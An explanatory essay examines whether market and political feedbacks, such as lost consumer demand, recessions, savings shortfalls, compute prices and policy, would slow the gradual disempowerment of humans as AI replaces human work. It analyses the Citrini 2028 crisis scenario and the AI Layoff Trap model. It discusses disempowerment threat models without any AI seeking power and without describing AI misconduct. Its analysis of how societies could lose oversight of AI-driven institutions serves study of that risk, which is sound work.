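# Would market and political feedbacks slow gradual human disempowerment by AI?

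## Human leverage and what would count as a brake

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace human participation in them. Firms, ministries and households each switch to a machine when they find that it does some job better or more cheaply than a person. After enough switches, people matter much less to how the economy and the state run, though nobody decided on that outcome. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and without the sudden seizure of control by one or more systems that much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI describes.

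Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues set out the idea of gradual disempowerment in January 2025. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), followed at the machine-learning conference ICML. They hold that the process could become irreversible and could plausibly end in human extinction. Others expect economic and political reactions to slow it long before that. Workers who lose their wages buy less. Tasks that machines cannot speed up grow expensive relative to everything else, which economists call the Baumol effect. New kinds of work may appear, and voters may revolt. The two sides disagree about how strong these reactions are and whether they last.

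### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and states serve people, to the extent that they do. The first is that people make explicit choices when they vote and decide what to buy. The second, which is easier to overlook, is that firms and governments need people to do things such as staff factories, run tax offices and fight wars. An employer who treats staff badly enough loses them, and a government that ruins its population loses revenue. This works even if nobody intends it. "Leverage" here means people's ability to make firms or governments take their interests into account because those institutions need their work, spending, taxes, votes or compliance.

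On this account, AI weakens both supports. People without wages have less to spend, and so less influence over what firms produce. Voters still choose politicians, but those politicians may come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to draft them. Once machines do the work, employers and governments lose little by neglecting people. Kulveit and colleagues even say that the fit between institutions and human interests has been "stable only because of the necessity of human participation".

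"Only" is a strong word there, since most democracies treat pensioners fairly well even though they do no paid work. But pensioners live in countries where most adults work, and other people's wages pay for much of what they receive, so their treatment is weak evidence about a country where almost nobody works.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer than they are now but lose influence, because the part of the economy that responds to them is a shrinking share of a fast-growing whole. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. The first could lead to the second, because humans need amounts of land, food and energy that are large on a global scale, and a population without influence has no way to keep those resources for itself. A brake could prevent absolute disempowerment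 without preventing the relative kind. A generous public income would do this, but only while someone kept paying it.

### Would people notice and stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that people would see disempowerment coming and stop it. First, a firm or government that keeps people in roles where machines do better loses ground to rivals that do not. Second, pressure in one domain spills into the next. If citizens try to protect their economic position through the state, the companies that profit from replacing them have a strong incentive to lobby against that and to shape public opinion. Their growing revenue pays for this effort, and each success brings in more. Meanwhile, the feedbacks that kept institutions responsive weaken, and AI may give states new ways to influence what citizens believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise.

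Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' theory is incomplete. In his reading, they include feedback only where it makes matters worse, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that periods of disruptive technological change have repeatedly produced organised resistance, and that the workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

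The charge is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider the feedbacks that favour people, but claim that displacement gradually weakens them. Jedlička lists mechanisms without estimating how strong any of them is, and he grants that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also expects a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies to push for that spread to continue. Still, he is right that someone has to examine the opposing forces one by one.

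In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson raises a different objection: a slow process gives people time to understand it, and powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone were losing out, everyone would have a reason to act. Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose, since some people would own the machines and collect the income. He finds the argument far more convincing as an account of how most people lose power to a small elite. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI systems do what their developers intend is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

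For someone who lives on wages, losing influence to machines may not differ much from losing it to the machines' owners. Only the part of Davidson's objection about time bears on brakes. Time helps only if people can still force a change once the harm is plain, and whether they can is what is in dispute.

A brake is a feedback in which the displacement of people produces a force that slows further displacement. A chip shortage is an obstacle rather than a brake, because it would slow the adoption of AI whether or not anyone had lost a job. A riot by people who have lost their jobs is a brake only if it makes employers or governments hold back from further automation.

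### Tasks, wages and the labour share

Several of the proposed brakes are economic, and most of them fit within the simple task model in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). The model treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts and selling the result. The tasks are ordered from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best, with N marking the top of the range. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. Automation moves I up, and the invention of new tasks for which people are the better choice moves N up.

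Automation reduces demand for labour by taking tasks away from people (the displacement effect). It also lowers costs and so expands output, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). The productivity effect does not necessarily outweigh the displacement effect. New tasks also bring people back into production (the reinstatement effect).

These forces affect the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest is the capital share, which goes to owners as profit, rent and interest. In the simplest version of the model, the labour share is N − I, the portion of the line that people occupy. If the line runs from 0 to 1 and machines do the first 0.4 of it, then N is 1, I is 0.4, and the labour share is 60%. If machines take over another tenth of the tasks, I rises to 0.5 and the labour share drops to 50%. If new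 human tasks then raise N to 1.1, while the oldest tasks fall off the bottom of the line, the labour share returns to 60%.

That simplest version assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one task or input can stand in for another, is exactly 1. For workers and machines, *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives the self-checkout that replaces a cashier as an example of easy substitution, and the pilot who works with an autopilot as an example of a machine making a person more valuable. When σ is below 1, a shortage of any one task limits total output, and whoever performs the scarce task can charge more for it. Acemoglu and Restrepo report estimates a little below 1 and use 0.8 in their own calculations.

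A low σ protects human workers less than it may seem to, because it measures how badly the economy needs every task, whoever performs it. If a machine learns to do the scarce task, the scarcity may persist for a while, but the person who used to do the task no longer collects the premium.

Many arguments on this subject overlook that wages can rise while the labour share falls. Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share. Suppose output is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so workers receive 60. If automation raises output to 120 and cuts the labour share to 55%, workers receive 66 and are better off. If the labour share instead falls to 45%, they receive 54 and are worse off, even though output has grown.

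*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also models the wage as a productivity effect minus a displacement effect. In its baseline, AI and workers complement each other, and wages rise even as income shifts towards capital. Wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for workers.

Technologies that are only slightly better than the people they replace can therefore be worse for workers than the most impressive machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about these "so-so technologies" because they have the full displacement effect but hardly any productivity effect.

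Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how the forces balanced out in the United States over seventy years. The figures are annual percentage changes, and the wage bill is total private-sector pay divided by population.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

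In the four decades before 1987, there was plenty of automation, but new tasks made up for almost all of the displacement. After 1987, displacement sped up and reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, slowed down. These estimates are approximate because Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred both from changes in each industry's labour share. When the share rose by more than wages and the cost of capital could explain, they attributed the difference to reinstatement, and when it fell by more, to displacement. Other changes in an industry could affect its labour share in the same way.

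Reinstatement is a brake, on the definition above, only if displacement itself helps to bring about the new tasks. It might, because automation saves a firm little when wages are low. As displaced workers push wages down, automation becomes somewhat less attractive and inventions that use cheap labour become somewhat more so. But this brake protects jobs by lowering pay.

How far the creation of new tasks for workers (reinstatement) would offset automation by AI is close to unknown. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% with no reinstatement and at about 60% when new tasks fully balance automation, so the result depends almost entirely on the rate of reinstatement, which the modeller has to choose. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed the research on AI and jobs and found no academic work that systematically tries to predict new occupations.

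### The American labour share since 1947

For most of the second half of the twentieth century, the American labour share stayed in the low to middle sixties. It fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *A new low for American workers*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the preceding year, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay, after inflation, by 0.7%, so workers earned more per hour but received a smaller share of output.

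The Commerce Department's measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, is also at a low. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

These numbers are mostly not evidence that disempowerment is already under way. Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* reports an estimate by the economists Zidar and Zwick that about a third of the decline comes from business owners who, for tax reasons, now take as profit what they would once have drawn as pay. The decline also began too early for AI to have started it or to be its main cause, though AI may be adding to it now. Economists at the New York Fed, in Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID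 Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), note large drops in the 2000s. According to S&P Global (2026), they also found that the fall since the pandemic resembled earlier ones, with the same forces at work within industries.

Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) calls the labour share a barometer of who has the upper hand between labour and capital. It is a decent barometer, but it measures only income, which is one part of leverage.

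### Four questions for any brake

People who say that something "will slow this down" may mean that it will slow economic growth, slow job losses, or preserve people's political say. Slow growth does not necessarily protect jobs. If firms in a country with a large call-centre industry replace their staff with a chatbot that is barely cheaper and rather worse, the jobs disappear while output hardly grows. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite automated customer service as an example of this kind of "so-so technology".

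Suppose the legislature then requires a human on every call. The staff get their jobs back, but a strike would threaten nobody because everyone knows the chatbot could take over again the next morning. Their wages now depend on the legislature, and their remaining influence comes from their votes. They would have had the same votes if the legislature had done nothing and they had lost their wages.

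Four questions help to keep these things apart.

1. **Which kind of leverage does it protect?** A monthly payment from the state keeps people spending, so firms still have a reason to court them as customers. It does nothing to restore the power to withhold work.

2. **Does it grow stronger as displacement deepens?** A brake that bites when a tenth of workers have lost their jobs and has faded by the time half of them have lost theirs buys time and little else. Some forces may pull apart here. Anger probably rises with job losses, while the number of people who can hurt an employer by walking out goes down.

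3. **Does it act on whoever decides to automate?** A cost changes a decision only if it reaches the person who makes it. Voters in one country can frighten their own government thoroughly and have no effect on a company that trains and runs its systems in another.

4. **Does it still work once AI can do the work that gave it force?** High pay for a scarce skill fails this one as soon as machines acquire the skill. Votes are the awkward case. Nobody has to be useful to cast one, so in principle a vote keeps its force in an economy with no human work in it at all. But somebody in power has to go on honouring the result, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would have much reason to do so once they no longer needed the voters for anything else.

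## The 2028 crisis scenario: would lost wages leave too few buyers?

The most obvious economic force that could slow automation is firms' need for customers. If enough people lose their wages, sales fall, and firms that cannot sell what they already make have little reason to install more machines. In February 2026, a small investment research firm published a story in which firms lose their customers and automation speeds up anyway.

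*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which Citrini (2026) wrote with the investor Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on two years of economic collapse. Citrini presents it as a scenario, not a prediction.

### How the spiral runs

In the story, layoffs of office workers begin in early 2026. At first, costs fall, shares rise, and firms invest their record profits in more AI. But the laid-off workers spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, and many others like her push down the pay of people who were already driving. Companies that sell to consumers see weaker sales, and they protect their margins by cutting staff and buying more AI. In Citrini's account, office workers hold half of American jobs but drive about three quarters of discretionary spending, so each lost job reduces spending a lot.

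Citrini illustrates the loop with ServiceNow, a real software company that charges clients per user. When the clients in the story cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then lays off 15% of its own workforce and spends the savings on the technology that is hurting it.

By the second quarter of 2027, the economy is in recession. Software companies default on their loans, and the losses spread to life insurers that had invested in them. Shares crash in November 2027, and lenders start to worry about mortgages held by people with excellent credit records. In June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its peak of October 2026. The labour share has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. Citrini calls the result "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through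 the rest of the economy.

Citrini says this loop has "no natural brake", because firms pay for AI out of the wages they save. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. That swap would appeal more to a firm with falling sales than to one with rising sales.

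### The market scare

The memo came out on a Sunday. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* blames it for the next day's losses of 821 points (less than 2%) on the Dow Jones index, 6.6% on the delivery company DoorDash, 9% on the investment firm KKR and nearly 13% on IBM. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests only that the memo may have been part of the cause. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, points out that investors were already nervous. The Supreme Court had just ruled against President Trump's tariffs, Trump had responded with new ones, and an American attack on Iran looked possible.

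Even if the memo caused the whole fall, a scare like this would do little to slow automation. The memo presented DoorDash as a business that AI agents would undercut, and investors weren't objecting to it replacing its staff. A company whose shares fall because AI threatens its business comes under pressure to cut costs, which is why the most threatened companies automate fastest in Citrini's story. Shareholders would slow automation only if they sold the shares of firms that announced layoffs, but in the story they buy them.

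In mid-2026 the American economy was not especially healthy, but it did not look like the start of a collapse in demand. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and KPMG's *June 2026 jobs report* (2026) attributes the latest drop mainly to people leaving the labour force. *USMNT team soars, job growth does not* (Gould, 2026) notes that employers added only 57,000 jobs that month, perhaps 40,000 of them because of the football World Cup. In a separate survey of households, employment fell by 507,000. Citrini itself was still "medium-term bullish on the US economy" in *Macro Memo* (2026). This evidence cannot rule out a crisis in 2028, but so far it does not support the scenario.

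### Following the money

A small example helps show what the memo gets right. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers receive 60 in wages and spend 95% of it. Owners receive 40 in profits and spend half. Consumption is then 57 plus 20, or 77. Households save the other 23, which firms invest in buildings and machines. The example leaves out the government and foreign trade for now.

AI then cuts wages to 30 and raises profits to 70. Firms can still produce 100, but workers now spend 28.5 and owners 35, so consumption falls by 13.5 to 63.5. Unless someone else buys that 13.5 of output, firms will stop producing it.

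| | Before | Wages fall, investment fills the gap | Wages fall, nothing fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Profits | 40 | 70 | 44.1 |
| Consumption | 77 | 63.5 | 40 |
| Investment | 23 | 36.5 | 23 |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 63 |

In the middle column, firms spend the extra 13.5 on data centres. Output holds, but workers can buy only half of what they bought before. Their share of consumer spending drops from 74% to 45%, so firms have less reason to care what workers want. This is relative disempowerment without a crisis, and nothing in this scenario slows automation.

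In the right-hand column, investment stays at 23. Firms sell 13.5 less, so they produce less and pay out 13.5 less in wages and profits. People who lose that income cut their spending by about 8.6. This lowers incomes again, so spending falls by about another 5.4, and so on in ever smaller rounds. If wages remain 30% of income, output settles at 63.

Profits in this column are 44, more than owners received before the layoffs, even though the economy has shrunk by over a third. Owners as a group end up worse off than before the layoffs only if investment also falls, to below about 21. They would prefer the profits of 70 in the middle column, but no single firm can bring the buyers back by keeping its own staff, because its workers do most of their spending at other firms.

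So lost wages can create a shortage of buyers, but the shortage does not necessarily hurt the people who decide to automate. Its size depends on how much more owners save than workers do. With the saving rates above, each point of national income that moves from wages to profits reduces consumption by 0.45 points. Citrini's ten-point fall in the labour share would open a gap of 4.5% of output, and halving wages would open a much larger one. Even the smaller gap would mean a serious recession if nothing filled it.

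Spending on data centres could replace some of the lost demand. In another 2026 note, Citrini puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $650 billion to $700 billion for the year, roughly 2% of American output. That spending would have to roughly triple to make up for a ten-point fall in the labour share, and rise even further if much of it went on imported chips.

### The economists' replies

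Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* separates the memo's claim about which jobs and industries AI will disrupt from its claim that this disruption will bring down the whole economy. Most economists who replied disputed the second claim. Brad DeLong, quoted by the journalist Josh Barro, called the attempt to turn good news about productivity into bad news about the economy "a conjuring trick, not an argument".

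Krugman supplies the argument missing from DeLong's line. He agrees that workers and investors who lose from AI will spend less, but argues that higher productivity lowers prices, so everyone else's income goes further and they spend more. He cannot think of a case in which a new technology caused a general crisis by destroying an industry. Streaming, for example, wiped out video rental shops within a few years with little effect on the wider economy. The technology boom of the 1990s did cause a recession, but only when it ended.

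Brian Albrecht similarly complains in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that Citrini stops at the first step, where workers lose income, and never considers what happens once the services they used to provide become cheap.

Citrini's own examples support this. In the memo, AI agents push the commission on the buyer's side of a house sale from 2.5–3% to under 1%. On a $500,000 house, a cut of two percentage points is $10,000. Citrini counts the estate agent's loss of that money but leaves out that somebody else involved in the sale now has it and can spend it.

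Still, Krugman goes too far when he says there is "no reason to believe" that disruption in one part of the economy will reduce demand overall. As the example above shows, demand could fall if the winners save a larger share of their gains than the losers saved of their wages. His reply is stronger when competition turns the cost savings from AI into lower prices than when a few owners keep them as profit. To fully protect a worker whose pay has halved, the price of everything they buy would also have to halve, and cheaper legal advice would do little to help them pay rent.

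Krugman allows an exception if the losers carry heavy debts, because they may then have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. A household that earns 100, pays 30 on its mortgage and spends 65 has only 30 left to spend if its income drops to 60, so its spending falls by more than half. Krugman sees no evidence that the losers from AI are in this position. But the second half of the memo is about this kind of debt, including $13 trillion of mortgages and over $2.5 trillion of private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds rather than banks. Albrecht says that Citrini never gives a specific reason why the usual stabilising forces would fail. The debts are such a reason, though Citrini asserts rather than shows that the losses would spread so far.

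"Ghost GDP" is harder to defend. National accountants measure output by what people, firms and governments buy, and they count unsold goods as additions to inventories, which firms do not keep building up for years. The economics blog post *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) argues that the new output "has to go somewhere" and is not all sitting in hoards of cash. The unnamed critic in *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* summarises the premise as AI destroying margins and jobs without "buying anything outside the sector". That premise is odd because the AI industry buys turbines, land, concrete and electricians' time.

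The company in Citrini's example spends $30 million less on staff and $15 million more on AI, so half of the lost payroll immediately becomes another company's revenue. "Ghost GDP" only makes sense as output that firms and owners buy and workers do not. Such output, shown in the middle column of the table, can certainly exist, but it would not cause a crash.

Marginal Revolution also questions whether the owners of the machines would collect the gains. If AI systems are plentiful but electricity or sites for data centres are scarce, the income goes to whoever owns the scarce resource. The post imagines regions with energy and data centres growing rich, and people moving there too slowly. This is a good reason not to assume that all the money goes to AI companies, but it is not much comfort to wage earners, since landowners and power companies are also owners of capital.

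Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports the firm's verdict that the real crisis is ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. Citadel argued that a lasting collapse in demand would need several unlikely things at once, including very fast adoption, almost complete replacement of workers and no response from governments. It also described how rising compute prices could slow automation. As firms automate, they need more compute (the computing capacity that runs AI systems), which drives up its price. Firms stop replacing people in a task once a machine costs more than a person.

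The mechanism is sound, and it acts directly on the firm that is deciding whether to automate. But it would take a very large price increase to stop automation at current wages. In the memo, an AI agent does the work of the $180,000-a-year product manager for $200 a month. She earns $15,000 a month, so the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before she was the cheaper choice. A smaller increase could be enough if people accepted much lower wages. High prices also encourage companies to build more chips and data centres, so the effect weakens over time unless something else limits supply.

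### What central banks and treasuries can do

A central bank would respond to missing demand by cutting interest rates. Lower rates encourage firms to build and households to buy homes, and they tend to weaken the currency, which helps exporters. But to fill the gap in the example, investment would have to rise by nearly 60%, from 23 to 36.5, while consumers were buying less. A central bank also cannot push rates much below zero. So rate cuts could probably deal with a gap of 1% or 2% of output, but would struggle with one of 13.5%.

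Citrini objects that no rate cut would change an agent's cost of $200 a month. That is true, but the objection conflates low total spending with low wages. Rate cuts can bring total spending back towards 100, but they cannot move wages from 30 back to 60, and cheap credit may even help firms to buy more machines.

A treasury has more direct tools. It could spend 13.5 itself, on things such as hospitals or roads. It could also borrow 14.2 a year and give it to workers, which would restore consumption to 77 because workers spend 95% of what they get. Or it could tax owners and give the proceeds to workers, but each unit transferred adds only 0.45 to spending, because owners would have spent half of it anyway. Closing the gap by tax therefore takes a transfer of 30, or 43% of all profits.

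Citrini notes that the American government ran deficits of about 15% of output during the pandemic. A transfer of 14.2% of output is about that size, but it would have to continue for as long as wages stayed low. After ten years the government would owe an extra 142% of a year's output, before interest, and most of the lenders would be the owners whose saving had caused the shortfall in spending. A transfer of just under 5% of output would be enough, at least at first, to offset the smaller, ten-point fall in the labour share that Citrini describes.

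Citrini's best point about policy is that falling wages would reduce federal revenue just when the government needs to pay workers more, because most of that revenue comes from income and payroll taxes. In the story, federal receipts are 12% below forecast by early 2028, and Congress argues over a tax on the use of AI while protesters block the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. A government can tax profits or AI use instead of wages, so the obstacle is political, and it is more serious if the owners of AI have most of the political influence by then.

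If the government does act, workers get their 14.2 and there is no slump, but a public income does not restore their power to withhold work. Preventing the slump also removes any pressure it would have put on firms to stop automating.

### Do slumps slow automation?

Weak sales could either slow automation or speed it up. A firm with weak sales has less money and less need for new equipment. But it also has a stronger motive to cut its payroll, and it would lose fewer sales by stopping work to reorganise.

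In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu used monthly survey data to follow routine employment in the United States through six recessions between 1970 and 2009. Routine jobs, such as assembly work and much clerical work, follow well-defined procedures and so are the easiest to hand over to a machine. The routine jobs lost in the first three recessions came back, but most of those lost in the last three did not. About nine-tenths of the fall in routine employment since the mid-1980s took place within a year of a recession. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that if routine jobs had recovered as they used to, total employment would have recovered normally too.

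This seems to count against the idea that a slump would slow automation. However, job losses may come later than the automation that causes them. A firm might install software in a good year, keep its clerks for a while, and let them go when business turns down. In that case the recession would determine only when the clerks lost their jobs.

Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, came closer to observing the decision itself. They used about 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to compare American cities that the 2007–2009 recession hit hard with cities it hit less hard. The share of advertisements that specified a level of education rose by about five percentage points more in the hard-hit cities than in the others.

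The higher requirements were still there at the end of 2015, long after competition for jobs had eased, which suggests that employers weren't just being choosier because many people needed work. The firms that raised them also tended to invest more in equipment such as computers, and the change was strongest in routine office work. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession pushed firms to reorganise around new technology and the more skilled people who could use it.

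The pattern may be specific to the United States. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2017) examined 71 recessions in 17 other rich countries between 1970 and 2011. It found that industries with more routine work, or more exposure to robots, did not regain jobs more slowly than other industries after recent recessions. Stronger protection against dismissal might explain some of the difference, but this is a guess.

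On this evidence, a slump is at best an unreliable brake, and in the United States it has more likely sped up the replacement of routine workers. AI could differ because better models depend on enormous data centres that need financing, whereas a firm in 2009 could buy computers off the shelf. A long shortage of finance would delay new models. But lost wages would have to cause the shortage for this to count as a brake, and firms could still replace people with the models they already had.

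### A brake through savings

In *Robots Are Us*, Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) describe a different way in which low wages could eventually hurt an automated economy. Firms in their model run short of capital rather than buyers, because lower wages leave people with less to save.

People in the model live for two periods, working and saving when young and living off their savings when old. Some of the young write software. At first software goes out of date quickly, so firms constantly need programmers. Then a technical advance makes code last longer. Programmers initially benefit because their code is worth more. But old code accumulates and eventually competes with the people who write new code, so their wages fall. The young then save less, so there is less money for the next generation's buildings and equipment, which the code needs to produce anything. Under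 some conditions, output ends up lower than before the advance.

To illustrate the savings step roughly, suppose young workers earn 60 and save half, so the next generation starts with capital of 30. If machines cut their wages to 40, they save 20, and the next generation has a third less capital. Less capital usually means lower wages, so that generation saves less again.

This feedback does slow automation, because displacing workers makes capital scarce, which makes new machines expensive. But it doesn't protect jobs or incomes, since it works by making later generations poorer.

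It also depends on what the owners do with their money. In the model, they are old people who spend everything before they die. The owners in the earlier example save half of their profits, and the shift from wages to profits raises the total people want to save from 23 to 36.5. As long as firms invest that money, capital grows and the savings feedback disappears. One economy is unlikely to suffer badly from both a shortage of buyers and a shortage of capital, because the first requires owners who save a lot and the second requires owners who save almost nothing.

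The savings feedback is probably weak in the United States today, because rich households save a large part of their income, companies reinvest profits without needing anyone else's savings, and foreigners can lend. It would be stronger in a country where pensioners owned most of the capital and were spending it, and where little money came in from abroad. Even there, the government could weaken it by taxing the generation that gains from the machines and giving the money to young workers. Benzell and colleagues show that this can prevent the decline, because the young save part of what they receive.

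## The AI Layoff Trap: why firms automate even when they see demand falling

Firms can foresee a shortage of buyers and still lay off workers before it arrives. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, even though its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected layoffs across the economy. He said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary, and that within a year most companies would "reach the same conclusion".

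*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a simple model to explain why a well-informed firm would automate even when it sees demand falling. The firm keeps everything it saves by laying people off, while other firms bear most of the loss when those workers spend less. The loss to other firms is the demand externality.

### The choice each firm faces

The model covers one sector with N identical firms. At first, people do every task. Each firm then chooses the share of its tasks, α, to hand over to AI, and lays off one worker per task. The choice depends on N and three other quantities:

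- s = w − c is what the firm saves when AI does a task, where w is the wage and c is the cost of the AI.
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)w is the spending that the sector loses with each automated task. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products, and those who lose their jobs recover a share η of their lost wages through new work or benefits.
- k measures friction. Firms automate the easy tasks first, and fitting AI into the next task costs kα, which rises as they go on.

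In one illustration, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set c at 0.3, λ at 0.5, η at 0.3, k at 1 and N at 7. With a wage of 1, s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.35.

All seven firms produce a fixed amount and sell it at the same price, so each receives a seventh of whatever customers spend. When one firm automates another task, it saves 0.7. The sector loses 0.35 in sales, but only 0.05 of that comes out of the firm's own revenue. The firm goes on automating until friction has eaten up the remaining 0.65:

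s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = 65%

If the seven firms instead chose a common rate to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole 0.35:

s − ℓ − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ)/k = 35%

The table works out both cases for every 100 that a firm used to pay in wages.

| | All firms automate 35% | All firms automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on labour | 24.5 | 45.5 |
| Lost sales | −12.3 | −22.8 |
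| Cost of fitting AI in | −6.1 | −21.1 |
| Change in profit | +6.1 | +1.6 |
| Workers' income (100 before) | 75.5 | 54.5 |

Every firm knows that all seven would earn more if they all stopped at 35% than if they all went to 65%. But if six stop at 35%, the seventh earns 6.1 more than before anyone automated if it stops there too, and 10.6 more if it goes to 65%. If the other six go to 65%, the seventh ends up 2.9 worse off than before anyone automated if it stops at 35%, and 1.6 better off if it follows them. In both cases it earns 4.5 more by going to 65%, so game theorists would call 65% a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. Rivals' layoffs reduce the firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it lays off its own staff, so they don't affect its decision.

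Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, sees this as an example of Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which, to survive, each firm has to do things that damage the economy all firms depend on.

In this example, the owners end up slightly better off than before AI but miss out on a further gain of 4.5, while workers lose 21 more than they would have at the lower rate. Workers would not choose a rate of 35% either. By the model's formulas, a planner who gave workers' income one third of the weight and profits two thirds would allow no automation.

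### One seventh of a brake

If customers never spent less, these firms would automate 70% of their tasks, the point where friction alone stops them. If each firm bore the full loss of sales caused by its automation, they would stop at 35%. Each bears only a seventh of that loss, so they stop at 65%, and falling demand lowers the automation rate by 5 percentage points instead of 35.

With N firms, each bears 1/N of the demand loss its own automation causes. A monopolist bears all of it and automates 35%. With two firms the rate is 52.5%, because a single competitor halves the restraint that falling demand puts on each firm. With a hundred firms the rate is almost 70%, and automation at that level adds almost nothing to any firm's profit.

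Without friction (k = 0), firms automate either everything or nothing. Suppose AI costs 0.5 (s = 0.5) and workers spend all their income in the sector (ℓ = 0.7). If all seven firms automate, each loses 20 for every 100 of its old payroll. If only one firm automates, it gains 40, and if only one firm doesn't, it loses 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm automates, though all would be better off if none did.

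But the dilemma arises only if s is smaller than ℓ. With the original values of λ and η, AI would have to cost more than 65% of the wage. At a cost of 0.3 and with no friction, replacing everyone also maximizes the firms' joint profit. So the dilemma applies only to AI that is somewhat cheaper than people. As AI gets cheaper, falling demand discourages layoffs less, even if firms bear the full loss. Once AI costs almost nothing and is easy to install, even a perfectly disciplined cartel would lay off its whole workforce.

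### Six remedies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six measures. A measure can slow automation only if it changes what a firm gains or loses by automating one more task, and several popular ideas don't change that.

A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates, so firms still choose a 65% automation rate. A tax on profits doesn't change their choice either. If the government takes 30% of profits, the automation rate that gave the highest profit before tax still gives the highest profit after it.

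The result on basic income covers only an equal payment to everyone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that it does not apply to every design, and that payments to laid-off workers alone would raise η. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, the basic-income campaigner Santens (2026) still disagrees with them about basic income but accepts their case for taxing automation. In his version of the tax, firms could avoid it by sharing their gains, for instance through a four-day week at full pay.

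Retraining also raises η. If laid-off workers recovered 80% of their wages instead of 30%, ℓ would drop to 0.1. The rate that maximises joint profit would then rise to 60%, and the rate that firms choose would rise slightly, to about 69%. Retraining closes most of the gap between the two rates by making layoffs less harmful, but it increases automation.

Giving workers a share of profits helps a little, because they spend part of it in the sector. But even if workers received practically all the profits, firms would automate 61% of tasks. No firm would share profits voluntarily, since each unit it gave away would bring back only 0.07 in sales. However, the workers in the model receive dividends without having a say in decisions. Employees who controlled the board would probably weigh their own wages against the extra profit, and the model does not cover that case.

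Agreements between firms work only if every firm joins. If four of the seven formed a pact, they would automate 50% and the other three would stay at 65%. If all seven joined, they would automate 35%, but each would gain by breaking the pact. Firms also cannot easily see how far a rival has automated, and punishing a rival does not bring back the jobs it has cut.

The sixth measure is a Pigouvian tax, a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that the task imposes on other firms. Here it is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.30. The firm now saves 0.7, pays 0.30 in tax and loses 0.05 in sales, so it stops automating at 35%.

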